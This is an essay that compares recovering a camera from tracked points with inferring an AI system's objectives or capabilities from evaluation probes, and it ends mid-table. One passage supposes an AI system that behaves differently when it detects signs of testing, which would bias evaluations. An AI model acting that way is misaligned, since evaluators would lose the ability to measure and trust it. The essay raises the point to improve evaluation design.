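# Can many observations pin down a hidden model? Camera calibration, inverse reinforcement learning and the number of probes an AI evaluation needs

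## Recovering a camera from tracked points, and the assumptions behind it

Match moving is a film production technique for working out a camera's position, direction and lens settings in each frame from the footage. Visual effects artists need this because a computer-generated dinosaur stays put on a real hillside only if the virtual camera moves as the real one did. The technique is one of many inverse problems, in which an investigator infers the unknown quantities that produced an observed result. Radke (2012), in *Matchmoving*, treats it as the same problem that computer vision researchers call structure from motion, and as a close relative of the methods mapmakers were already using in the 1950s to estimate the shape of terrain from photographs.

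People who evaluate AI systems also face an inverse problem. They can give a system prompts or put it in a simulated environment and record what it does, but they usually want to know which objectives the behaviour serves, or how capable the system is on tasks nobody has tried yet. Whether enough tests could settle these questions, as enough tracked points can settle what a camera was doing, depends on why the method works for cameras.

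The same three terms apply to cameras and AI systems. The hidden model is the set of unknown quantities that produce the observations, such as a camera's settings or an AI system's objectives. A probe is one chosen test whose result the investigator records, such as a tracked point for a camera or a prompt for an AI system. The observation rule is the function that gives the expected result for any hidden model and any probe.

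### From tracks to a camera

First, a program or an artist picks out features, small patches of the image (such as a bright spot or the corner of a window) distinctive enough to follow from frame to frame. Each feature yields a track, a list of its horizontal and vertical positions in every frame where it is visible. Then a solver looks for a camera movement that would have produced all the tracks. Foundry, a maker of effects software, says its tracker relies on parallax, the shift of near objects against far ones as the viewpoint moves.

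Before tracking software, artists lined up the computer-generated material by hand at a few key frames and interpolated between them. Stoddart (2002), in *Computer Vision in the Post Production Industry*, dates the first commercial tracking product to 1995 and the first fully automatic one, from his own company, to 2001. The trade still uses such programs. Thacker (2026) reports on a new version of SynthEyes, which adds a tool for small flat surfaces on which ordinary trackers slip. Neural networks can also estimate the camera and the scene in a single pass, and *CamChoreo* (2026), a study of camera movement in video, prefers them for shots full of moving people. The classical solver is more useful to consider here because it comes with an explicit argument for why its answer should be right.

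That argument starts from a projection function. Write *camera* for the list of numbers that describe the camera in one frame: its position, its orientation, its focal length (which governs how large things appear) and anything else that affects how the lens forms an image. Write *xyz* for the position of a point in space and *XY* for its position in the frame. Then

XY = P(camera, xyz)

Three numbers describe the point in space and only two describe its image, so the projection discards depth. Anyone reasoning backwards from the image, even with a camera whose settings are all known, gets a set of candidate points:

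P′(camera, XY) = {xyz : P(camera, xyz) = XY}

This set is a straight line that runs from the lens out into the scene. The feature lies somewhere along it.

Now take two frames, i and j, and a feature on something that does not move, such as a building. The line from the first frame passes through the feature and so does the line from the second, so the two lines have to meet. Lines in space usually miss each other, and the requirement therefore excludes most pairs of cameras. The pairs that survive form the set

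C = {(cameraᵢ, cameraⱼ) : P′(cameraᵢ, XYᵢ) ∩ P′(cameraⱼ, XYⱼ) ≠ ∅}

One track is never enough, because C is infinite. If the scene is a single black point in a white void, the first camera can be anywhere, with any lens, as long as it is turned so that the point falls on the right spot in the frame. The same is true of a second camera placed anywhere else, so the pair passes the test whatever positions and lenses we choose.

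Each further track gives another set of the same kind, and the true pair of cameras belongs to all of them. What remains after n + 1 tracks is the intersection

F = C₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

F is the feasible set: all the hidden models that agree with every observation so far. A new track can remove candidates from it and can never bring one back, and as long as the measurements are exact the truth survives every cut. The whole appeal of the method lies in this one-way shrinking. (Measurements never are exact, so working solvers look for the closest fit in place of a strict intersection.)

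Autodesk's *How the solver computes a solution* describes a solver that selects a small number of "root frames" instead of testing every pair of frames. It selects more of them where the camera is moving, makes three rough guesses for each, improves the guesses, and then extends the solution to the frames in between. Once the cameras are in place, the lines from them to a feature cross at the feature's position in space. Together, the features form a cloud of points to which artists can attach a digital object, such as a dinosaur.

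Even then F does not shrink to a single answer. The scene "could be a house or a doll house", as Autodesk puts it, since a model at one tenth of the size, filmed by a camera that moves one tenth as far, gives identical tracks. The ambiguity is wider when the lens is unknown as well. Hartley (2013), in *Projective Reconstruction*, writes each camera as a matrix Pᵢ and each point as a vector Xⱼ, so that the image is the product PᵢXⱼ, and then inserts any invertible 4 × 4 matrix H:

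PᵢXⱼ = (PᵢH⁻¹)(HXⱼ)

The changes to the cameras and the points cancel out in every image. Hartley also states that, given enough points in a suitable arrangement, all solutions are related to each other in this way. The solutions form an equivalence class, a group of hidden models that no probe of the permitted kind can tell apart. A hidden model is identifiable if enough observations can narrow the feasible set to one such class.

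How much the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the reconstruction is for. An effects artist doesn't need to know the scale, because the dinosaur can be scaled to match the house. Hartley's wider family of solutions would be too ambiguous for this work, since it includes scenes in which the corners of the house are no longer square. More tracks of the same kind would not help, but outside information does. *A Taxonomy of Structure from Motion Methods* (2025) mentions the usual source, a checkerboard that lets the crew measure the camera's internal settings separately.

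### Two lenses that fit the same picture

A small example shows how a second observation can do what the first cannot. For a simple lens and a reasonably distant object,

image height = focal length × object height ÷ distance

If an object 2 m tall makes an image 20 mm high, the camera could have a 50 mm lens and be 5 m away, a 100 mm lens and be 10 m away, or any other combination with 10 mm of focal length for every metre of distance. Suppose a second object of the same height stands 5 m behind the first.

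| Lens | Distance to first object | Image of first object | Image of second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 5 m | 20 mm | 10 mm |
| 100 mm | 10 m | 20 mm | 13.3 mm |

Measuring the second image distinguishes the two lenses from each other and from every other possible lens. If the first object is d metres away, the second image is 20d/(d + 5) mm high. This height always increases with d, so a single measurement of it determines the distance, and therefore the lens.

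Film-makers use this in the dolly zoom, which the cameraman Irmin Roberts devised for Hitchcock's *Vertigo*. The camera backs away from an actor while the lens zooms in. If the distance grows from 5 m to 10 m while the focal length grows from 50 mm to 100 mm, the actor's height on the film stays the same, but everything behind the actor gets larger. A viewer who measured only the actor's height could not tell that the camera had moved or the lens had zoomed.

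The second object is informative because it stands at a different distance from the camera. Even a hundred more 2 m objects beside the first would each measure 20 mm under either lens, so they could not distinguish the lenses. The calculation also relied on knowing that both objects are 2 m tall and 5 m apart, which the picture does not show. Without those facts, the picture could be of the doll house, since objects 20 cm tall and half a metre apart, the nearer one half a metre from a 50 mm lens, also give images of 20 mm and 10 mm.

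### An AI system in place of the camera

The closest thing to match moving in AI research is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what an agent values from how it behaves. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes, among other examples, a psychologist who studies a mouse by rearranging its maze. An environment, such as the maze's layout, consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns each state a number representing how much the agent is assumed to value arriving there. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, such as which way the mouse turns at each junction.

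Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term planner for a procedure, rational or not, that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A perfect planner finds the best route to the cheese, while a poor one may forget where the cheese is. The parallel with XY = P(camera, xyz) is fairly close: the reward function corresponds to the camera's settings, the environment to the point in the scene, the policy to what the investigator observes, and the planner to the observation rule. Amin and Singh intersect the sets of reward functions that fit each experiment, as a solver does with cameras, although here too some ambiguity always remains. Their psychologist built the maze and so already knows the environment, whereas the effects artist has to recover the positions of the points along with the camera.

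Large language models fit the scheme with some adjustment. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the state, the model's reply as the action, and the model's objective as a hidden reward function that scores replies.

A capability can be modelled without a reward function. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a hidden quantity that, combined with the difficulty of each task, predicts success across tasks. The paper extends the idea to propensities, which are tendencies such as risk aversion that a system can have too much or too little of. In one illustration, a system that prefers red objects has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red can lead it to pick the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, only a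 strong preference can. A system that takes the red pot in the first case and the blue pot in the second has, on the simplest reading, a preference for red worth more than $1 and less than $100. Either test alone would have left one end of that range open. Evaluators are now assembling many such tests. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers a collection meant to place a system on a scale from −3 to +3 for each of several tendencies.

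### The argument in five assumptions

The inference from "enough tracked points recover the camera" to "enough tests recover the objective" can be set out as follows.

1. The investigator knows the observation rule, and so can compute what any candidate hidden model would produce on any probe.
2. The hidden model stays fixed across probes.
3. The hidden model has few unknowns.
4. The probes vary in the ways that matter, so that candidates which agree on some probes disagree on others.
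5. Errors are independent of the hidden model: whatever makes an observation inaccurate has nothing to do with the quantities under investigation.

Conclusion: enough probes identify the hidden model up to an equivalence class.

Researchers also reason this way about AI systems. Bou and colleagues fix in advance a formula that converts differences in reward into probabilities of preferring one reply to another. They assume that a single list of reward weights underlies all the data, and they treat each comparison as a separate noisy draw. These are reasonable starting assumptions for a method, but cameras satisfy the five assumptions for reasons specific to cameras.

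Geometry supplies the observation rule for a camera. Light travels in straight lines, and if a wide-angle lens bends them, the artist can correct the distortion or let the solver estimate it. The rule can still be slightly wrong. The Pixel Farm's *Camera Solver*, the manual for a tracking program, tells users to suspect the focal length or the distortion values when every track looks good but the camera movement is still incorrect. For an agent, the observation rule is the planner, and no theory specifies it the way geometry specifies the camera's. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent chooses the best action, either always or with random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner cannot rule out any reward function.

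All the points in a frame share one hidden model, the camera, because they come from a single exposure. The camera moves between frames, so the solver gives each frame its own position and orientation, but the scene has to hold still. Artists mask out actors because they move. *CamChoreo* warns that a solver can mistake a person's movement for the camera's when the person fills much of the frame. An AI evaluation has no equivalent of the single exposure. The evaluator gives the system prompts one at a time, in different contexts and sometimes to different versions, and has to assume that its objectives stay the same throughout.

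Cameras also have few unknowns, partly by nature and partly because practitioners keep the number low. In the typical shot that Stoddart describes, the solver can take the shape of the pixels as given and assume that the optical axis runs through the middle of the picture. The remaining unknowns are six numbers per frame for position and orientation, one focal length for the whole shot, and perhaps a little distortion. Letting the focal length vary often produces unstable results, so effects supervisors resist zooms "despite pressure from the director". If every setting is free, F may stay large no matter how many features the artist tracks. The number of unknowns varies enormously across AI questions. A capability on a single scale is one number, and a reward function for a small maze has one number per square. There is no agreed list of parameters for a large language model's objectives,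 and Bou and colleagues get one by assuming that reward is a weighted sum of features computed by a fixed encoder.

For variety, The Pixel Farm asks for roughly equal numbers of trackers in the foreground and background, and cautions that when there is little parallax, several different camera motions may fit the tracks equally well. Six or more points that an artist places carefully sometimes give a better solution than fifty automatic ones. Stoddart describes a failure that should worry evaluators more. The tracks cover a small part of the scene, and the artist then adds something far outside it, such as a distant horizon behind a close-up view. The horizon slides because the tracks don't constrain the camera solution there. Evaluators face much the same problem when a system has answered a thousand similar prompts well and is then deployed on a different kind of task.

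The assumption that a camera operator would be least likely to think of stating is that tracking errors are independent of the camera. Tracks go wrong because of film grain, reflections, repeated patterns and motion blur. Motion blur does depend on the camera, since a fast pan blurs the picture and makes features harder to follow, but it does not favour any particular wrong answer. Nor does a 50 mm lens start producing pictures like those of a 100 mm lens when someone calibrates it. Independence is a much less safe assumption for an AI system. If the system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, and that dependence reflects its objectives, then the errors come from what the evaluator is trying to measure, and more probes of the same kind may only make a wrong answer look better supported.

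## How many points are enough, and when no number is

Comparing the number of measurements with the number of unknowns gives a first estimate of how many tracked points a solver needs. The estimate is right for most shots if the artist knows the lens. Otherwise it can be far too low, and in some cases no number of points is enough.

### Counting measurements and unknowns

Suppose that n points are visible in all of m frames. Each point has a horizontal and a vertical position in each frame, which gives 2mn measurements. With a known lens, each frame has six unknowns, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation, and each point has three more for its place in the scene. Seven of these 6m + 3n numbers are out of reach of any image: three for where the whole arrangement of cameras and points stands, three for which way it faces and one for its size. The solver can set those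 seven to anything, so the requirement is

2mn ≥ 6m + 3n − 7

For two frames this becomes 4n ≥ 3n + 5, so at least five points are needed. Each point supplies four measurements and adds three unknowns, which leaves a net gain of one equation. *Fast Iterative Five point Relative Pose Estimation* (2026) reaches the same number by counting only the unknowns about the second camera relative to the first. The rotation between them takes three numbers and the direction of movement takes two. The distance moved isn't counted because it depends on the scale.

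Extra frames cannot always make up for having too few points. With only three points, each new frame adds six measurements and six unknowns, so the system stays two equations short no matter how many frames are added. With four points, three frames are enough. With a single frame, each new point adds two measurements and three unknowns, so the shortfall grows.

If the focal length is unknown but the same in both frames, there is one more unknown to solve for, and the minimum rises to six points. Stewénius, Nistér and colleagues treat this case in *A Minimal Solution for Relative Pose with Unknown Focal Length*.

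| Points seen in both frames | Measurements | Unknowns, lens known | Unknowns, one shared focal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 6 | 24 | 23 | 24 |

If the camera zooms between the frames there are two unknown focal lengths, and the minimum is seven.

### Ten solutions from five points

A system with as many equations as unknowns usually has a finite number of solutions, but there may be more than one. For example, x² = 9 has one unknown and two solutions. The equations for cameras are also polynomials, and researchers call a reconstruction problem minimal when typical images give it a finite, non-zero number of solutions.

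Kruppa proved in 1913 that five points seen in two frames allow at most eleven solutions for the relative pose of the cameras, and later authors reduced the limit to ten. Nistér's *An Efficient Solution to the Five-Point Relative Pose Problem* gives a fast method for finding these solutions as the roots of a tenth-degree polynomial. Some roots are complex numbers and correspond to no real camera. In 100,000 random trials, the polynomial had 4.55 real roots on average. When Nistér also required every point to lie in front of both cameras, an average of 2.74 solutions remained over ten million trials, although all ten remained in two of them.

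The six-point problem with a shared focal length has fifteen solutions, again including complex ones. This kind of ambiguity is easy to remove. The surviving candidates usually place a further point in different positions, so one more match tends to identify the correct solution. Nistér found that seeing the same five points in a third frame also generally leaves a single answer.

### Equations that repeat each other

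The count fails more seriously when every lens setting is free. Even the several hundred points that an automatic tracker easily supplies will not determine the lenses from two frames. *Snapshot of Algebraic Vision* (Kileel and Kohn, 2022) gives such a camera eleven unknowns instead of six. The additional five describe the focal length, the place where the optical axis meets the picture, and the shape of the pixels. Two frames then have 22 + 3n − 7 unknowns against 4n measurements, so fifteen points would be enough if the count were reliable.

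To see why, take a point in the first frame. Its line of sight runs out into the scene, and the second camera sees that line of sight as a line across its own picture. The matching point must lie somewhere on this line. Write x and x′ for the positions of the point in the two frames, each as a list of three numbers (horizontal position, vertical position and a 1). There is a 3 × 3 matrix M such that

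x′ᵀMx = 0

for every correct match. M is the fundamental matrix of the two frames. It depends on the lenses and on how the cameras stand relative to each other, but not on the points. It has nine entries. Multiplying all of them by the same number makes no difference to the equation, and the determinant of M is always zero, so only seven of the nine are free to vary.

Seven matches narrow M to at most three candidates, and an eighth normally selects one. From then on, a new match only confirms an equation that M already satisfies. Two cameras with free lenses have fifteen unknowns, once the seven for overall position, orientation and scale are gone. M supplies seven numbers, which leaves eight undetermined. Those eight are also what remains of Hartley's 4 × 4 matrix H, which has fifteen free numbers, after subtracting the same seven. (In inverse reinforcement learning, an unknown planner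 leaves a similar kind of freedom.)

The naive count was wrong because it treated every equation as new information. The equations x + y = 3 and 2x + 2y = 6 are two equations in two unknowns, but infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy both, because the second equation is the first one doubled. The number of independent equations in a system is called its rank. This system has rank one, and repeating either equation a hundred times would not raise it. An evaluator who reports the number of prompts in a test is likewise reporting the number of equations rather than the rank, which is what matters.

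Even with known lenses, having as many measurements as unknowns does not always make a problem minimal. *PLMP* (Duff, Kohn and colleagues, 2019) lists the arrangements of points and lines for which the two numbers are equal when every camera sees everything. There are 39, not counting the extra lines that can be added to any two-frame problem without affecting the balance, and only 30 are minimal. Two of the nine that fail have exactly five points in two frames, with some of the points lying on the same line.

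To test whether an arrangement gives a minimal problem, they generate a random scene and random cameras, compute the images, and work out how each equation responds to a small change in each camera unknown. If the matrix of these responses has full rank, 6m − 7 for m cameras, then any small change in the unknowns affects at least one equation, and the problem is minimal. Theorems about recovering reward functions use rank in the same way. But the test needs a formula for the observation rule, which evaluators of language models rarely have.

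Luong and Faugeras (1997), in *Self Calibration of a moving camera from point correspondences and fundamental matrices*, show that matches across three images are enough to recover an unknown lens, as long as it stays the same. Each pair of frames gives seven numbers. Five describe the relative position of the cameras, which leaves two conditions on the five lens settings. Two frames are therefore too few, but three frames make three pairs and give six conditions. If every setting can change in every frame, H still applies no matter how many frames are added.

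### Shots that defeat the solver

A shot can also have enough points, and enough rank in general, and still fail because of how the points or cameras are arranged. A degenerate configuration is an arrangement of probes that leaves the feasible set large however many probes are added. The hundred objects at equal distance in the two-lens example were a degenerate configuration because they all gave the same equation.

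Flat scenes are the most familiar case. If all the points lie on a wall, the second picture of the wall is a stretched and skewed copy of the first, and eight numbers describe the stretching and skewing. Four matched points determine those eight numbers, which then determine where every other point on the wall appears in the second picture. The artist therefore gets only eight useful numbers, whether they track four points or four thousand.

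With a known lens, there are five unknowns for the second camera and three for the position and tilt of the wall, matching the eight numbers that two frames provide. Nistér reports at most two solutions in this case. If the frames share an unknown focal length, there are nine unknowns but still eight numbers, so one degree of freedom remains. A third frame adds eight numbers and only six unknowns, which is generally enough. But if every lens setting can change from frame to frame, each new frame adds eleven unknowns and only eight numbers, so the shortfall grows with more footage of the wall.

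The next case is a camera that turns on a tripod without moving. With a known lens, the equation for a match can be written x′ · (t × Rx) = 0, where R is the rotation between the frames and t is the direction of the camera's movement. If the camera only turned, Rx points the same way as x′. Then t × Rx is perpendicular to x′, so the equation holds for every t. The matches contain no parallax and therefore no information about depth.

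Images from a tripod pan do contain information about the lens. Hartley's *Self-Calibration from Multiple Views with a Rotating Camera* recovers the lens settings from three or more images taken from one spot. A tripod pan is therefore degenerate for working out how far away the hillside is, but it can show which lens the crew used. The loss of depth also matters little to an effects artist, because when the viewpoint never shifts, a dinosaur of the right apparent size looks right at any distance.

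Self-calibration means recovering the lens from the footage alone, and camera movements that prevent it are called critical motions. Stewénius and colleagues give two for a pair of frames with a shared unknown focal length. In one, the two optical axes are parallel. In the other, the axes meet at a point equally far from both cameras, as happens when a camera circles an actor at a constant distance and keeps the actor centred. In their numerical tests, the solver still found the fundamental matrix in both cases, but not the focal length.

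Estimation is even more fragile when the two cameras have different unknown focal lengths. Kocur, Kyselica and Kúkelová (2023), in *Robust Self-calibration of Focal Lengths from the Fundamental Matrix*, point out that the standard formula fails whenever the cameras' optical axes meet, which is common because photographers tend to centre their subjects. The formula also gives poor results when the axes nearly meet. It returns the square of each focal length, and noise can make that square negative, in some conditions for more than a fifth of samples.

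Longer footage does not always help, because some camera motions leave the calibration ambiguous no matter how many frames are used. *Critical Motions and Ambiguous Euclidean Reconstructions in Auto-Calibration* describes these critical motions for the case where only the focal lengths are unknown. One is movement in a plane along a conic section, such as a circle or an ellipse, with the optical axis tangent to the path. A camera on the bonnet of a car, pointing straight ahead while the car rounds a level bend, moves in nearly this way.

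Knowing the lens removes most of these failures, but not all. *Critical Curves and Surfaces for Euclidean Reconstruction* notes that two views can be ambiguous only if both cameras and every point lie on a ruled quadric, a type of surface that includes the shape of a cooling tower. Few scenes meet this condition exactly.

In *Critical Configurations For Radial Distortion Self-Calibration*, Wu (2014) processed footage from a drone flying parallel to the ground with a wide-angle camera pointed straight down. The software estimated the lens distortion wrongly and reconstructed roughly flat ground as a curved surface. Wu shows that a wrong distortion combined with a suitably curved ground produces the same motion across the picture as the right distortion and a flat ground. This ambiguity can persist even when the camera's movement is known exactly. Because both answers fit the tracked points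 equally well, a good fit doesn't rule out the wrong one, and a longer flight of the same kind would only add more points that fit both.

No shot determines the scene's overall position, orientation or scale, but this doesn't distort its shape. A degenerate configuration can distort the shape, as it did with the drone's curved ground, but it depends on the shot, and another shot of the same place may not have it.

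### Adding what the images lack

One remedy is to supply the lens settings instead of estimating them from the images. Crews can write them down, and digital cameras often store them in the image file. Given only approximate settings, Nistér's program worked on farmhouse footage in which a single plane filled the picture for long stretches.

The supplied focal length has to be roughly right. Nistér reran another sequence, filmed on a turntable, with focal lengths ranging from a twentieth of the correct value to three times the correct value, and the reconstruction came out visibly misshapen. Even a one per cent error can matter. Stewénius and colleagues found that when the noise in their simulated images was below half a pixel, treating the focal length as unknown gave better results than fixing it at a value one per cent off.

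A calibration target, such as a checkerboard, removes the unknown points because the position of every corner on the board is known. A single picture then has eleven unknowns, six for the camera's position and orientation and five for the lens. Six known points in general position would give twelve measurements. But a checkerboard is flat, and one picture of it gives only eight independent measurements no matter how many squares it has, so the person calibrating the camera has to photograph it from several angles. Each picture adds eight measurements and six new unknowns for position and orientation, so three pictures give 24 measurements for 23 unknowns.

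Wu also shows a drone flight in which the camera varied its direction of travel and viewing angle, which the first flight had kept constant. The same software then recovered flat ground. Varying the probes this way adds no expense and needs no special equipment, as long as the crew plans it before flying.

When nobody can reshoot or calibrate, the solver can use a prior, an expectation about the lens that does not come from the footage. Kocur and colleagues allow both the focal lengths and the optical centres of two cameras to vary, which leaves infinitely many combinations that fit the fundamental matrix equally well. Their method picks the combination closest to values chosen in advance, such as a typical focal length and an optical axis through the middle of the picture. This gave more accurate focal lengths than the standard formula, even with inaccurate priors. But the prior selects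 one combination without ruling out the others, so if the real lens is unusual, the images cannot be used to correct the choice.

### Priors learned from other people's footage

Since 2025, neural networks have increasingly provided such expectations. The best known are feed-forward networks, which produce their estimates in a single pass. *VGGT-∀* (2026) describes one of them, VGGT, as recovering cameras, depth, point positions and matches between images together. According to *Keystone* (2026), such a network typically returns the camera's rotation, position and lens settings for each image, along with a depth map and a confidence map.

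Some of these networks can return a focal length from a single photograph. Points alone cannot determine it, because by the count above every point in a single frame adds more unknowns than measurements. The missing information comes from training. A network trained on a great many images of rooms and streets can recognise walls and doors, and can exploit the fact that walls are usually vertical and doors are usually about two metres high. It would presumably mistake a well-made doll house for a full-size house, but what looks like a house in a photograph is nearly always a real one.

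These learned expectations can be better evidence than the matches. *LiteCalib* (2026) estimates the lens settings from each image separately and passes them to a five-point solver, which was faster and more accurate than the alternatives tested. When the solver then adjusted the settings to fit the matches between the two images, the estimated camera positions got worse, because two images with some false matches contained less information about the lens than the network had learned in training.

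Training data can mislead too. *LiteCalib* also tested feed-forward networks on photographs with uncorrected lens distortion, and they did poorly unless a separate program supplied the lens settings. *Keystone* suggests a likely reason. Most of these networks describe each camera as free of distortion, often with the optical axis through the exact centre of the picture, so they cannot describe the true camera. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) tries to measure how much of VGGT's robustness comes from learned expectations and how much from geometry. It compares VGGT with classical methods after hiding parts of the images, changing the lighting and the cameras, and building scenes with ambiguous structure.

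Scale remains a problem for networks too. In *Deep Bundle Adjustment*, Chui, Andrade-Loarca and Cremers (2026) train a network that works from matched points. They score it on rotation, lens settings and the direction of movement, but not on the distance moved, which lets them combine training sets that measure length on different scales.

The classical solver is still more accurate where it has good tracks. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) rendered new views of an auditorium from estimated cameras and scored how closely they matched real photographs (higher is better). Cameras straight from a feed-forward network scored 16.5. Refining them with classical matching raised the score to 22.6, and a fully classical reconstruction reached 23.3. The classical method scored 23.0 with only a sixteenth as many image features, so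 in that scene the thousands of additional features raised the score by only 0.3.

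## Noisy measurements and bundle adjustment

Real measurements rarely agree exactly. Suppose a third object, also 2 m tall, stands 10 m behind the first one in the two-lens example. With the true camera, a 50 mm lens 5 m from the first object, the three images are 20, 10 and 6.67 mm high. An artist measures the first and third correctly but records the second as 10.5 mm, 5% too large. The second image then implies that the first object is 5.53 m away, while the third implies 5 m. No camera fits both, so the feasible set is empty, and further measurements cannot bring the true camera back into it.

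The same happens with tracked points. If a track is off by a fraction of a pixel, two lines of sight that should meet at the corner of a window narrowly miss each other. Match movers nearly always choose the closest fit. They could instead widen each constraint by the likely size of the error and keep every solution that still fits.

### Finding the closest fit

Bundle adjustment estimates all the cameras and points jointly by minimising the total mismatch between predicted and measured image positions. The bundles are the rays of light that run from the points to each camera. Triggs, McLauchlan and colleagues, in *Bundle Adjustment*, trace the method to work that Duane Brown and his co-workers did for the US Air Force in the late 1950s. In its basic form it minimises

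E = Σ ‖XYᵢⱼ − P(cameraᵢ, xyzⱼ)‖²

where the sum runs over every frame i and every point j visible in it. The distance inside the bars is the reprojection error, the gap between where the artist or tracker found the point and where the current estimate would put it. Squaring has a statistical justification: if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve of the same width, the smallest E belongs to the hidden model that makes the measurements most probable.

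No formula gives the minimum directly, so the solver approaches it in steps. For example, with the three objects, suppose we treat the first image as exact. The focal length is then 10d mm, where d is the distance in metres to the first object. Only d is unknown, and the predicted heights of the other two images are 20d/(d + 5) and 20d/(d + 10).

1. Start with a rough guess, say 10 m. The predictions are 13.33 and 10 mm, so the measured heights are 2.83 and 3.33 mm smaller.
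2. Linearise, which means working out how fast each prediction changes with d and treating that rate as constant. At 10 m, one more metre adds 0.444 mm to the second image and 0.5 mm to the third.
3. Solve for the change in d that would minimise the squared error if the rates really were constant. It is (0.444 × −2.83 + 0.5 × −3.33) ÷ (0.444² + 0.5²), or about −6.5 m.
4. Apply the change and repeat until d stops moving.

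| Distance | Predicted second image | Predicted third image | E (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 m | 13.33 mm | 10.00 mm | 19.14 |
| 3.46 m | 8.18 mm | 5.14 mm | 7.69 |
| 5.01 m | 10.01 mm | 6.68 mm | 0.24 |
| 5.28 m | 10.27 mm | 6.91 mm | 0.11 |

The next step changes the distance by less than a centimetre. The result, a distance of 5.28 m and a 52.8 mm lens, is a compromise between the two measurements.

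A real shot has thousands of unknowns. The rates form a matrix J with a row for each measurement and a column for each unknown. If r is the list of mismatches, the change δ in the unknowns solves (JᵀJ)δ = Jᵀr. As in the test for minimal problems, the rank of J determines whether the solution is unique.

A bad starting guess can make the procedure fail. From 30 m, the first step leads to −41 m, behind the camera. Solvers therefore shorten the steps by adding a positive amount to the diagonal of JᵀJ, and they increase that amount when a step would make the fit worse. The procedure can still stop at a local minimum that isn't the best fit overall, so it usually starts from an estimate from another method, such as the five-point solver.

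### Mismatched tracks

Some errors are far larger than a bell curve would predict. A tracker may jump from one window to the identical window next to it. If the typical error is one pixel and this track is off by 20, its squared error equals that of 400 ordinary measurements, and the solver will distort its estimate of the whole camera movement to reduce it.

One remedy is a robust loss, which grows more slowly than the square for large errors. Triggs and colleagues give an example that combines a bell curve with a constant background of mismatches. If z is the error divided by its typical size, the cost is

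−log(exp(−z²/2) + ε)

where ε reflects how common mismatches are. With ε = 0.01, an error of one typical size costs 0.48, close to the 0.5 that ordinary least squares would give it (with the usual factor of a half). An error of 20 typical sizes costs 4.6 instead of 200. Beyond about four typical sizes the cost hardly rises, so the solver gains almost nothing by bending the camera movement to accommodate a bad track. Deleting tracks whose errors exceed some threshold has much the same effect, although it requires a sharp decision about tracks that are merely blurred or partly in shadow.

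A robust loss needs a reasonable initial estimate of the cameras, because it identifies mismatches by their errors relative to that estimate. Random sample consensus (RANSAC) provides one. With a known lens, the program picks five matches at random, computes the cameras that fit them, and counts how many of the remaining matches fit to within a few pixels. It repeats this many times, keeps the solution that fits the most matches, and normally refines it using all of those matches.

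The method works because it needs only one clean sample. If half the matches are wrong, the chance that five random ones are all correct is 1 in 32, so about 145 draws give a 99% chance of at least one clean sample. With an unknown lens and seven matches per sample, the number of draws rises to nearly 590.

RANSAC also relies on mismatches being inconsistent with one another. If a crowd walks across the frame together, more matches may fit the people's movement than fit the building behind them. The same limit applies to robust losses, which work because a typical blunder affects only a few measurements. Triggs and colleagues point out that when an incorrect projection model affects all the measurements about equally, an investigator may notice that something is wrong but cannot fix it by cleaning the data.

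### Keeping a set of answers

Bounded-error estimation keeps the intersection from the original argument but replaces each exact constraint with a band. A candidate survives if every prediction lies within a tolerance e of the measurement. *CLOSURE* (2024), a study of object position and orientation, describes the underlying assumption as noise that is "unknown but bounded". The method needs no bell curve, and it returns a range of answers instead of a single best one. (Some researchers instead give every candidate a probability, an approach that also appears in work on reward functions.)

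The distances that remain possible depend heavily on the tolerance. For the three objects, with the first image again treated as exact, they are:

| Tolerance | Second image allows | Third image allows | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mm | 5.31–5.75 m | 4.78–5.23 m | nothing |
| 0.3 mm | 5.20–5.87 m | 4.67–5.35 m | 5.20–5.35 m |
| 0.6 mm | 4.90–6.24 m | 4.35–5.71 m | 4.90–5.71 m |

The actual error was 0.5 mm. A tolerance of 0.6 mm keeps the true distance of 5 m, and a tolerance of 0.2 mm leaves an empty set, which at least shows the artist that something is wrong. A tolerance of 0.3 mm is dangerous because it gives a narrow, plausible range that excludes the true distance.

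Spacecraft that have to approach other objects in orbit face this problem in practice. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) locate eleven known points on a satellite in each image, draw a disk around each one, and keep every position and orientation that puts all eleven points inside their disks. They set the sizes of the disks from errors on labelled images, so that the set they keep should contain the true position and orientation with a chosen probability. But the labelled images were computer renderings and the test images were photographs of a physical mock-up, and the network that locates the points makes larger errors on the photographs.

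When the target was 90%, the set contained the truth for 80.4% of the photographs taken in diffuse light and 66.0% of those taken under a harsh lamp. Another 8.0% in diffuse light and 18.1% under the lamp were silent failures, in which the set was not empty but excluded the truth. With a target of 70%, which allows smaller disks, silent failures reached 43.5% in diffuse light. Chenni and colleagues then used another network to make the renderings look like the photographs and set the disk sizes again. Silent failures fell to at most 3.3%, but the answers became less precise. In two example images with the 90% target, the radius of the typical disk grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

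*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) discards whole regions of candidate positions that could not have produced the image within a given noise budget. A wide enough tolerance is always safe, since in the extreme it excludes nothing, so the method aims for the smallest set that still carries its guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the noise budget is right.

### Probes that magnify errors

How much a measurement error changes the answer depends on where the probes are. In the two-object example, if the second object is s metres behind the first, a small percentage error in measuring the second image causes a percentage error 1 + d/s times as large in d, the distance to the first object.

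| Gap between objects | True second image | Measured 5% too large | Estimated distance | Estimated lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
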